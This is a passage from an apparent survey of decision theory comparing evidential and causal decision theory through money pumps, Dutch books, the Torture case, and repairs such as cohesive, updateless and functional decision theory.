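By this standard, Chloe should take both boxes, may open either door, and should take envelope X. She knows in advance that in the envelope game she will average half as much as Erica, who takes Y. Chloe accepts this and concludes that people can predictably do worse because they are rational. Her position is consistent, but she has largely given up the idea that rational people should expect to do well. Erica keeps that idea, but she has to give people credit for money they did nothing to produce.

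Wells's case is useful partly because it doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. Before the agent sees the light, Erica's standard and Chloe's both favour taking the box for free. The EDT agent can therefore criticize its own later purchase without appealing to CDT.

Weatherson's game with a coin and a demon avoids Ahmed's objection about credences. All the choosers say "Up" if the coin lands heads, and they all know this, so they have the same beliefs when it lands tails. EDT agents still earn less on average than followers of Gallow's theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, had already argued that the wealth of EDT agents in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalize.

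Ahmed has also attacked the excuse that two-boxers never had an opportunity to make more money. In a paper on Frankfurt cases, where someone stands ready to intervene if an agent is about to choose differently, Ahmed argues that people cannot use this excuse if they think the agent in such a case lacks the opportunity to do otherwise.

### Boxes filled against the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which a CDT agent hands over money it could have kept. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, so a buyer finds the $3 only a quarter of the time and loses an average of $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An EDT agent does this calculation and buys nothing.

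A CDT agent can't now affect what is in the boxes, so it uses its present credences. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its credences that the seller predicted it would take box 1, box 2 or neither. Then:

Pr(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

Pr(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, the two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. The agent therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, and buys it. After paying, it updates on its choice and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

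The seller doesn't have to predict especially well. If she were right only 55 per cent of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, and the CDT agent would still expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are predictable enough in rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure, that an online program won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

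So far this is only an expected loss. To make it certain, the seller visits the agent on Monday, after filling the boxes for Tuesday's sale, and offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. That day, the CDT agent views its Tuesday purchase as it would view anyone else's, and expects to lose 25 cents on it. It can't commit to buying nothing, so it pays the 20 cents. If it had turned down both offers, it would have lost nothing, whatever was in the boxes. The seller also doesn't need to know more than the agent does, since someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling her.

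A simpler scheme would be to charge the agent for undoing its purchase on Tuesday, but an agent with foresight might then refuse to buy. A bookie can avoid this problem by betting with the agent both while it chooses and just afterwards. Take Gallow's game with the doors, and suppose a CDT agent is evenly undecided between them:

1. As the agent chooses, the bookie offers it a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if there is money behind the door it opens. The agent gives this a probability of 0.5 for either door, so it values the ticket at $50 and buys it.
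2. Once the agent has chosen, but before it sees what is behind the door, it is only 20 per cent confident that the money is there. The bookie now offers it $30 for a promise to pay him $100 if it is. The agent expects to owe $20 on average, so it accepts.

The $100 payments cancel out and the agent has lost $10 in every case. The bookie makes his second offer whether or not the agent bought the ticket, so foreseeing that offer is no reason to refuse the ticket. The agent changed its mind after learning which door it had chosen, but it knew all along that its confidence would fall to 20 per cent whichever door that was. An EDT agent would have valued the ticket at $20 from the start and refused it.

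The scheme depends on the agent being undecided. If its credences about which door it will open were already settled, it would learn nothing new by choosing. But in this game, a CDT agent that became confident it would open the black door would start to prefer the white one.

### A bet on the past, and a virus

Ahmed's case Betting on the Past needs no predictor. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents a version in which the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. The agent must either raise its arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on whether P is true, where P is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws, guarantees that the agent will keep its arm down.

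| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent loses $1 if it raises its arm, since P is then false, and gains $1 if it keeps its arm down, since P is then true. An EDT agent therefore keeps its arm down. An agent following the usual version of CDT reasons that it can't influence yesterday's events or the laws of nature, so raising its arm is $9 better whether P is true or false. It raises its arm, although it can be sure that anyone who does so loses $1.

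Ahmed and Kment both think this is a mistake. Raising the arm pays more in each column, so it is not a certain loss in the sense used for money pumps. A causalist can say, as in Newcomb's problem, that the agent who lost $1 could not have won $1. That answer sounds less convincing here, since the agent is certain that neither the $10 gain nor the $10 loss can happen.

The counterfactual blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* is a companion to the scandal e-mail problem. A researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. A CDT agent would pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. He would not release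 it if the agent were disposed to refuse.

But an EDT agent that learned of the virus would pay as well, since refusing is still the worse news. The case is about whether an agent should give in to a threat that the blackmailer made only because he expected it to work, and it doesn't favour EDT over CDT.

### How causalists reply

CDT agents lose in these cases because their credences about their own acts change. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a good version of CDT should take this change into account during deliberation. His example is a Dutch book that Ahmed proposed in 2014. The agent can press a button, which costs it $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw the press and earns it $1 if she didn't. It can then bet that her prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

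| Plan | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so it will take the bet. Ahmed points out that if the agent is more than 50 per cent confident that she predicted it would press the button, CDT tells it to press, for a certain loss of 50 cents. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that this confidence should not survive deliberation. As the agent comes to favour not pressing, it should also become confident that the predictor foresaw this. It can then settle on not pressing, expecting to gain 50 cents, with no reason to reconsider. It could also settle on pressing, because once it is sure that she predicted it would press, not pressing looks worse. Schwarz's version of CDT requires the agent to choose the best of its stable options, so the agent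 avoids the loss. He concedes that an agent might not avoid it under a version that permits any stable option.

This defence is much less effective against Oesterheld and Conitzer. In the sale of boxes, none of the three choices is stable. An agent confident that it will buy one box prefers the other, and an agent confident that it will buy neither thinks both are full. The agent may end up evenly undecided between the boxes, with each still looking like a 50 per cent chance of $3. If the seller can foresee which box the agent finally takes, the agent loses 25 cents on average.

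The agent would do better to toss a coin that the seller couldn't predict, because it would then find the money half the time. However, orthodox CDT never requires it to use the coin. If the seller could see the agent tossing a coin and would respond by emptying both boxes, the agent would choose without one and lose as before. Defending CDT by insisting that its true followers are always unpredictable would also mean that no computer program whose code the seller can read could ever follow CDT.

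Other replies change CDT. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, considers a closely related problem in which Jack Spencer and Ian Wells think a rational agent should play it safe. He argues that CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk, so causalists can either adopt a risk-averse version or deny that playing safe is rational. A slightly risk-averse buyer might decline Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes, but the seller could raise the prize. If she were right 90 per cent of the time, she could afford to put $9 in the boxes. The buyer would then see at least an even chance of gaining $8, at the risk of losing $1.

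Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves suggest a more cautious theory. The buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for that option. It would buy nothing, because each box is probably empty under at least one of the distributions. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Kment responds to Betting on the Past by combining EDT and CDT. On his proposal, an agent should evaluate its options by EDT on the assumption that facts beyond its influence determine what it will do, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't, then average the two evaluations, weighted by its credence in each assumption. The agent in Ahmed's case is certain of determinism, so it keeps its arm down. A drawback is that Kment's theory also departs from CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*,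 defends CDT against a related argument by Elga about determinism. She treats the laws of nature as a kind of predictor, and her defence relies on how a CDT agent's evaluations change with its credences about its own act.

### Whether the losses are of the same grade

Without the advance offers, EDT does worse in Wells's case than CDT does in the sale of boxes. An EDT agent that looks at the light pays $3,000 for nothing, whichever way the coin landed. A CDT agent that buys a box loses only on average, and makes $2 whenever the seller has guessed wrong. With the advance offers, the EDT agent is certain to lose $2,000 and the CDT agent is certain to lose 20 cents. The size of the sums is unimportant because the exploiter can change the stakes. A CDT agent is also certain to lose $10 on the bets on the doors, even without an advance offer, so neither theory is less seriously exploitable than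 the other.

Oesterheld and Conitzer still think that CDT's inconsistency is harder to excuse. An EDT agent changes its preference after seeing something, such as the contents of a box. A CDT agent wants on Monday to avoid buying a box and on Tuesday wants to buy one, though nothing has happened in between to explain the change. This difference would be an advantage for EDT if its agents responded to what they saw. In Wells's case, though, the agent pays for the box whether the light is on or off, so it could have used either observation as its excuse.

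In both cases, paying in advance makes sense for anyone who expects to follow the theory later. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an agent that followed EDT on Monday and CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents. This parallels Weatherson's remark about the CDT agent that expects to convert to EDT. The trouble comes from the later choice, which the rival theory avoids in each case. The CDT agent takes Wells's box for free, and the EDT agent doesn't buy the seller's boxes.

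Coherent credences protect an agent from every ordinary Dutch book, but switching between EDT and CDT protects an agent from some kinds of exploitation while exposing it to others. A critic can still use these cases to argue that both theories need repair, but would need some other reason to prefer one of them as it stands.

Defenders of either theory can excuse its losses in the same way. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers another of Ahmed's cases, in which an agent faces a Newcomb problem for $100 and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Under Schwarz's version of CDT, the agent takes one box and bets that the predictor was right, although taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would pay $50 more in either state. He defends this as he defended the halfer who follows CDT, on the grounds that the agent controls only its present choice. The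 same defence is available to an EDT agent that has just paid $2,000 to avoid seeing a light.

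## 2024: paying to make bad news less informative

An EDT agent that pays not to see Wells's light is at least protecting itself from a later choice that it would regret. The same is true of Mary when she buys earplugs and of the investor that buys a spam filter. Isaacs and Levinstein designed Torture to be a case in which the payment protects the agent from nothing and can buy only better news.

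### Two rounds of lights

Captors abduct John and toss a fair coin where he can't see it. If it landed heads, they will eventually free him unharmed. If it landed tails, they will torture him. Before he learns which, they put him in a cell for two rounds of the following:

1. A light flashes. After heads, it is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. After tails, it is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1.
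2. If the light is green, John has nothing to decide. If it is red, the captors offer to rig the device for $1, so that any later light will be red however the coin landed.
3. The captors erase John's memory of the round.

John knows all this, but he can't tell which round he is in. If he pays in the second round, he gets nothing for the dollar, because there is no later light. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He cares a little about money and far more about not being tortured. He now sees a red light.

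Under EDT he should pay, but under CDT he should keep his dollar, since nothing he does can change how the coin landed. He should also keep it under functional decision theory, because the coin doesn't depend on his decision procedure either.

If John never pays, every red light is genuine, and seeing one raises his credence in torture to 0.9. If he pays whenever he sees red, then seeing a red light tells him that the lights in his two rounds are either both red, or green and then red. If both are red, the probability of torture is 0.9, because only the first light was informative. If they are green and then red, it is 0.5, because both lights were informative and they cancel out. John can't rule out either sequence, so his credence in torture is between 0.5 and 0.9.

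To see how far it falls, imagine 2,000 captives, with the coin landing tails for half of them:

| | Always pay on red | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights after tails | 1,890 | 1,800 |
| Red lights after heads | 290 | 200 |
| Share of red lights that follow tails | 86.7% | 90% |
| Captives tortured | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total paid | $2,180 | $0 |

Rigging the device adds 90 red lights in each group. That is a small increase after tails but a large one after heads, so red becomes weaker evidence of tails. If torture is as bad for John as losing $1,000,000, the drop from 90 to 86.7 per cent is worth about $33,000 to him. Because he probably pays in the other round too, he would pay up to about $17,000 each time he saw red.

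The dollar he pays now can't have affected the light he is looking at. Paying is still good news, because he may be in the second round, and paying now is a sign that he also paid in the first. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns its customers the day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends them false alarms. Nobody should pay the fee, and EDT does not recommend paying it to spoil future warnings. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee in the past.

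A clock on the cell wall would therefore stop John from paying. If he knew he was in the first round, he would be 90 per cent confident of torture whether he paid or not, so he would keep his dollar. In the second round, he could then work out that he had not paid in the first, so paying would bring him no good news.

### What paying costs

Before the first light, John's plan for red lights is no evidence about the coin. He thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of torture under either plan, and the plans differ only in money. The table's columns describe what an unrigged device would show.

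| Plan | Red first (50%) | Green, then red (9%) | Green both times (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay on red | −$2 | −$1 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Always paying costs John $1.09 on average. This plan is dominated because it never does better than refusing and does worse in two of the columns. John pays nothing if both lights are green, so the loss isn't certain. The offer is the same at every red light, so whoever collects the money doesn't need to know how the coin landed or be better informed than John.

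The captors could make the loss certain with an extra step that Isaacs and Levinstein don't include. Before the first round, they could offer to remove the rigging option for $1. John would accept, since he expects to lose $1.09 otherwise. He would then be $1 worse off in all three columns than if he had kept the option and never used it.

Isaacs and Levinstein use these averages to turn the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. Non-payers foreseeably keep more money than payers, and the captors torture them no more often. A defender of EDT could reply that John should compare himself only with people who are looking at a red light, as Ahmed and Price proposed in the baseball case. Torture follows a smaller share of red lights for payers than for non-payers, but only because payers create extra red lights. The narrower comparison seems even less relevant here than in Mary's case, because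 her two ways of betting at least won different amounts of money after the same announcement.

The averages alone are limited evidence. Weatherson pointed out the same year that for almost any two decision theories, someone can construct a case in which one does better on average. Torture is stronger evidence than an ordinary difference in winnings because it is hard to name anything John gets for his money.

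### The Relevance Limiting Thesis

The calculation so far assumes that John should treat "I am seeing a red light now" as evidence about the coin. Some philosophers deny this. They think information about where or when one is should not affect one's credences about what the world is like, a view Titelbaum called the Relevance Limiting Thesis in 2008. On this view, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once, which rules out two greens and favours none of the remaining sequences over the others. Halfers in the Sleeping Beauty problem usually reason this way.

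The thesis removes John's reason to pay. He can rig the device only after he has seen a red light, so paying can't affect whether he sees at least one. Under both plans, the probability that he sees at least one red light is 0.59, and the probability that he does and the coin landed tails is 0.495. His credence in torture is therefore 0.495 / 0.59 ≈ 0.839 whether he pays or not, so an EDT agent does not pay the dollar.

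Isaacs and Levinstein report a general consensus that the thesis is false. In one argument against it, each green light becomes the sequence green, green, red, and each red light becomes green, red, red. John then sees both colours however the coin lands. The thesis implies that a flash of either colour would give him no information about the coin, although most flashes are green after heads and red after tails.

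They also give a version of Torture that works even if the thesis is true. The captors toss another fair coin to decide whether the first light will be bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John can no longer have the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red light, he learns that there is a dim red light in one of his rounds, which is information about the world and not just about his place in it. Titelbaum used the same device in Technicolor Beauty.

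Suppose John pays at every red light. Half the time the dim light comes first, and it is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. The other half of the time it comes second, when it may be red because John paid at a bright red light. It is then red with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 after tails and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 after heads. So:

Pr(tails and dim red | pays) = ½ × ½ × (0.9 + 0.99) = 0.4725

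Pr(heads and dim red | pays) = ½ × ½ × (0.1 + 0.19) = 0.0725

Pr(tails | dim red, pays) = 0.4725 / 0.545 ≈ 0.867

If John never pays, the corresponding figure is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Halfers and thirders should accept both results. They disagree when the number of awakenings depends on the coin, but John goes through two rounds however it lands. Under EDT he pays, at an average cost of 2 × $0.545 = $1.09, as before.

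### What connects the two payments

The bright and dim lights create a difficulty that the original version did not have, because John could pay at dim red lights and refuse at bright ones, or the reverse. Isaacs and Levinstein write that he would prefer paying at every red light to either of these mixed plans, but they omit the calculation, and they are wrong about the plan of paying only at bright lights. When John sees a dim red light, only a payment at an earlier bright light could have made that light more likely. Paying only at bright lights would therefore leave his credence in torture at the same 0.867 and save him a dollar now.

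The case stipulates that John is certain he does the same thing at every red light, so he can't choose that plan. But the stipulation now has to link choices made in two situations that look different, as Conitzer's Dutch book did with the white and black rooms. In the original version, the two red lights are indistinguishable, so the link is hard to doubt, but John can avoid paying by accepting the Relevance Limiting Thesis. In the version that defeats the thesis, he can avoid paying if he has good evidence that his choices at bright and dim lights are unrelated.

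John doesn't need to be certain, as Isaacs and Levinstein say, and even a very weak link between his choices at dim and bright lights would be enough. If torture is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and paying at a dim light makes him just one percentage point more confident that he also pays at bright ones, that news is worth at least $300 to him, so he would still pay the dollar.

For people who regard memory loss as a failure of rationality, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a variant in which John has a twin and both are sure they will choose alike. They don't give the details, but it could work like this. The same coin decides both men's fates, one twin sees the first light and the other sees the second, and neither knows who went first. If John sees red, he may be looking at a light that his twin paid to rig. His own payment is a sign that his twin would pay, so the figures are again 0.867 and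 0.9. The Relevance Limiting Thesis doesn't help him, because he knows which twin he is, and so "John sees a red light" is already a fact about the world.

Replacing one forgetful agent with two people weakens Torture less than it weakened Conitzer's case. Paying gives each twin only evidence about what the other twin does, whereas a prisoner in a Prisoner's Dilemma gains something by betraying the other.

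### Comparison with the earlier cases

Isaacs and Levinstein rank Torture above the earlier counterexamples partly because it needs no outside predictor. John predicts only himself, and people often know how they would behave in a familiar situation. They find it odd that Arntzenius relies on forecasts about whether bets will win, and that his bettor loses only in the long run. They reject Wells's comparison because, like Ahmed, they think its two agents face different problems. They think XOR Blackmail supports the charge that EDT manages the news, but it requires an exotic predictor.

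They also stress that no later decision depends on the payment. John therefore can't excuse paying as a way to prevent a later mistake, as the agent in Optional Newcomb can. His first dollar affects his later choices only by guaranteeing that the captors will ask him for a second.

Their remaining reason is that the tickle defence doesn't apply. John can't learn how the coin landed from any craving to pay, and what matters is what he actually does at red lights. This is right as long as he is certain that he always makes the same choice, since even a last-minute change of mind would then imply the same change in the other round. This certainty plays the role that the perfect predictor plays in XOR Blackmail. Without it, the defence could work, because if John already knew from introspection what he does in the other round, his present choice would give him no further news about it. But he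 would have to know this almost perfectly, because even a very weak link between the choices is enough to make him pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would probably change the verdict. If John has decided to pay, he can see that refusing would save him a dollar without changing his risk of torture, so paying is not ratifiable. They distrust the requirement because it forbids every option in some problems. It doesn't do so here, since refusing is ratifiable, but their argument is against EDT without additions. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that other philosophers have argued that neither ratifiability nor tickles can reconcile EDT with CDT. Khan builds on Simon Huttegger's newer attempt to reconcile them, which models how an agent's credences change as it deliberates.

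Ahmed defines an ostrich narrowly, as someone who tampers with their own beliefs. John isn't an ostrich in this sense, because he reasons correctly about a light that he knows may be rigged. Isaacs and Levinstein decline to argue about the word. They claim that EDT gives foolish advice in Torture because of how it treats news.

Isaacs and Levinstein also say that an EDT agent will directly manipulate a signal to get good news, which is slightly misleading. John manipulates a signal when he pays in the first round, but EDT would give him no reason to do so if he knew which round it was. He pays because he wants evidence that he has already spoiled the signal, and spoiling the next one is a side effect.

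Ahmed had already accepted something close to this in 2021. He says that EDT favours options that "scramble their own signals of bad news", which he considers unorthodox but defensible. John scrambles the light's signal rather than one sent by his own act, but someone comfortable with that recommendation may not find John's payment much worse.

### Defences of paying

Defenders of EDT do not seem to have published a reply that names Torture. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni defends a general position that covers it. He combines EDT with the view that self-locating information can be evidence about the world. He admits that this combination can recommend what he calls managing the anthropic news, meaning news about one's own place in the world. He finds this counterintuitive, but no worse in kind than what EDT recommends in the smoking case or in XOR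 Blackmail, where he is willing to accept its advice.

DiGiovanni's main argument is about losses that an agent can foresee only before the information arrives. If John could commit before the first light, then under EDT he should commit to refusing, and he would lose nothing. If he can't, he has already seen a red light by the time he chooses, and DiGiovanni sees no reason why he should choose as though he hadn't. This answers the complaint that John departs from a plan he would have preferred. It is a weaker answer to Isaacs and Levinstein's objection that what John buys when he pays is worthless.

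DiGiovanni also argues that people should not choose their rule for updating to suit their decision theory. An EDT agent would be doing that if it adopted the Relevance Limiting Thesis merely to save a dollar in the original version of Torture. He has some sympathy for the thesis on other grounds, but he cites Conitzer's Dutch book as evidence that adopting it would not protect an EDT agent from exploitation.

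In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), he questions the use of such cases more generally. He thinks an intuition about what someone should do can only help people find the reason behind it, which they must then assess separately. The intuition itself is not a reason for or against a decision theory. He traces the intuition that one should smoke to the principle that deciding isn't about managing the news. But he also feels strongly that one should cooperate with an exact twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the reason for that sounds to him like managing the news. Someone who can't find another justification for cooperating might come to accept news management.

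Such a person has a reason to treat Torture differently from the twin case. Twins who both cooperate are better off than twins who both defect, but John's two payments leave him poorer and in just as much danger. Followers of functional decision theory make this distinction, cooperating with the twin but refusing to pay the captors.

Isaacs and Levinstein partly agree with DiGiovanni about method. They accept that intuitions about verdicts differ and that any sensible theory succeeds by its own standard, so they try to make EDT's standard itself look foolish. DiGiovanni suggests that his approach would arguably undermine most money pumps and Dutch books too, because their proponents criticize a pattern of choices without identifying what is wrong with the preferences behind it. This objection applies less to Torture than to the earlier cases, since a critic can object to a single payment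 without mentioning any other choice John makes.

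## Proposed repairs, 2004 to 2026: choosing a policy before the information arrives

John would keep his money if, at the red light, he stuck to what he wanted to do before the first flash. A similar policy would help most of the agents in the earlier cases. Mary wants to back the Yankees until the predictor speaks, and the investor wants to refuse the researcher until the e-mail arrives. Both lose because they choose again once they have the information.

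The repairs try to make the agent act on the policy it would have chosen ex ante, even when its present information favours something else. A policy π prescribes an act π(M) for each message M that the agent might receive. Its news value before any message arrives is:

V(π) = Σ Pr(M | π) × V(M and π)

The agent finds the policy with the highest value, waits for the message, and does what the policy prescribes.

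Such an agent still uses information. At the races, the bettor's best policy is to switch to Dunaden if the groom reports a limp. His policy doesn't affect how likely the report is, or provide evidence about it, and what happens after one report doesn't depend on what he would have done after another. In such cases, the best policy prescribes the best act for each message, which is what EDT recommends. The e-mail case is different because the e-mail is far more likely to reach an investor that would pay, so Pr(M | π) varies with π.

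### Binding oneself

In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory by arguing that an agent that could bind itself would not need a new theory. Meacham retells their example in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, a loss of 10 units. She thinks that each decision has no bearing on the others. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she accepts every offer and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve is not irrational and only lacks the useful ability to bind herself.

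The general idea, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. By this standard, many of EDT's losses would not count against it. If Mary could bind herself before the predictor spoke, she would bind herself to backing the Yankees. An investor that could bind itself before the researcher investigated would bind itself to refusing to pay. But an EDT agent that could bind itself only after the e-mail arrived would bind itself to paying.

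The principle would help CDT less. Meacham imagines a Newcomb predictor who makes her forecast before the agent is born. An EDT agent would still bind itself to take one box, because doing so is evidence that she predicted it would. A CDT agent would not, because binding itself cannot influence the forecast.

Meacham rejects the principle, however, because giving the agent a way to bind itself changes the decision problem, and doing well in the new problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the old one. He does excuse losses that no decision rule could avoid without binding. EDT's loss in the e-mail case isn't one of these, since an investor who follows CDT would refuse without any binding.

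### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever had the chance. The agent evaluates comprehensive strategies. These assign an act to every decision problem it might face, where a problem consists of its credences, utilities and options at that time. The value of a strategy S is:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

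The sum runs over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S. This credence is the ordinary conditional credence in the evidential version, while in the causal version it is based on what would happen if the agent followed S.

Meacham wrote before the e-mail case existed, but his rule clearly implies that the investor should refuse. If the initial credences are those the investor had before the researcher investigated, its choice of strategy is no evidence of a scandal, so refusing has the smaller expected loss. Reading the e-mail determines which part of the strategy the investor applies, but doesn't change how it evaluates the strategy. The investor therefore still refuses after reading the e-mail, and has no reason to use a spam filter.

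The rule doesn't require willpower or an earlier decision to adopt a plan. An investor that first heard of the researcher from his e-mail could still ask which strategy would have been best. But the rule evaluates each strategy as if the agent were sure to follow it, which can be dangerous. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink.

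### Conditioning on an act or on a policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe two ways for an EDT agent to evaluate a sequence of choices. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed so far, a its next act, and π its policy for later acts. The two versions predict the next observation e as follows:

Action-evidential: Pr(e | h, a)

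Policy-evidential: Pr(e | h, a, π)

The policy-evidential agent therefore also treats its future acts as evidence. The two versions are equivalent for CDT, because intervening on later acts provides no extra evidence.

Their example involves a parasite that attracts people to cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, or skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten. Neither version of the agent would stroke the kitten, since that would be evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent considers this before meeting any kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor, while the action-evidential agent goes to the doctor.

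By these definitions, the investor pays the researcher under both versions, even though the policy-evidential version sounds like the repair the investor needs. Once the e-mail has arrived, it is part of h and only one choice remains to be made, so the investor makes the same comparison under both versions as under ordinary EDT.

The investor also can't avoid this by planning ahead, because both versions allow only time-consistent policies, in which each act is still the best one when its turn comes. Everitt and colleagues use this requirement to exclude plans to do something improbable if it rains so as to make rain less likely. It also excludes a plan to refuse the researcher, which would make the e-mail less likely but require an act that the agent would no longer favour if the e-mail came. The investor would therefore buy the spam filter under either version. To refuse, the agent has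 to evaluate policies with credences that don't yet include the message, because conditioning on a whole policy isn't enough.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, instead treat an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals as input and returns an act. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of that function would have the best results, including results that occur because something else has computed the same function.

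Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and one shows 7336, the other will too. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent depends on the agent's decision function in this way, but a gene or brain lesion does not. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking case.

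The investor applies the rule to the e-mail by asking what would follow from each output. The output would affect the researcher's prediction but not whether there is a scandal. Paying is therefore still a dominated plan, as it was before the e-mail arrived, and the investor refuses. Soares and Levinstein present FDT as a solution to the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT.

It is hard to say what would follow if the function had a different output. Logic determines what a function returns for a given input, so all but one of the outputs the agent considers are logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. It is also unclear which predictors depend on the function. A predictor who forecasts choices from statistics about similar people may have no model of the agent's reasoning.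 The distinction matters in Newcomb's problem, but the investor should refuse the researcher whichever way he makes his forecasts.

### Updateless evidential decision theory

The term "updateless" comes from Wei Dai, who proposed an updateless decision theory in 2009. In an updateless version of EDT, the agent chooses the policy with the highest news value by its starting credences, without updating them first. This is close to the evidential version of Meacham's rule, and an agent who follows it refuses the researcher for the same reason. If John follows it, he keeps his dollar, because his policy is no evidence about the coin and paying only costs him money.

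Updateless EDT and FDT differ on the smoking gene. Jeffrey's smoker receives no message, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. If he starts out regarding smoking as evidence of the gene, quitting still has the higher news value, so he should quit under updateless EDT but smoke under FDT. Updateless EDT keeps an agent from changing its plans when it receives a message, but the agent still chooses the plan with the highest news value.

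### The thousand dollars in plain sight

A drawback of these theories appears when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. She puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that sees both boxes full can take both and get $1,001,000, or leave the $1,000 and get $1,000,000.

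Under EDT and CDT, it takes both. An agent choosing a policy in advance would compare the following values, assuming that it takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty:

Leave the $1,000 if both are full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Take both if both are full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The agent therefore has to leave $1,000 that it can see, although taking the money could not make the million disappear. Meacham discusses a harsher version in which the best policy is to take only the second box, whatever it contains. If the predictor makes a mistake, the agent must take only a box that it can see is empty.

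| Theory | The e-mail | Both transparent boxes full | The smoking gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Takes both | Quits |
| Policy-evidential version | Pays | Takes both | Quits |
| Updateless EDT | Refuses | Leaves the $1,000 | Quits |
| FDT | Refuses | Leaves the $1,000 | Smokes |
| CDT | Refuses | Takes both | Smokes |

Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the money by comparing the boxes to a problem from Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 once they get there. In the city she no longer needs the driver, so under either EDT or CDT she wouldn't pay. The driver can tell this, and leaves her to die. Many people think the traveller should pay. But her problem has the same structure as the one with the boxes, with the rescue in place of the million, so Yudkowsky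 and Soares see no good reason to pay the driver and still take both boxes. People may judge the two cases differently partly because they feel they owe something to a person who saved their life.

They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to a plan, it should be rational to act as though one had. Binding can be expensive. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a CDT agent pays $300,000 to sign a contract before Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast. The contract will cost the agent $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An agent that the predictor could rely on to take one box without a contract would save the $300,000.

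Their other arguments are that agents who leave the $1,000 nearly always get the million, and that FDT agents never expect to be worse off for having information. The second claim needs a qualification, because an agent can lose money by being disposed to seek information even when the information itself does no harm. In the earlier case of the black and white boxes, the predictor leaves $2 only for agents she expects not to look out of the window. The prediction depends on the decision to look, so an FDT agent would decline to look and would pay up to about $1 to avoid looking.

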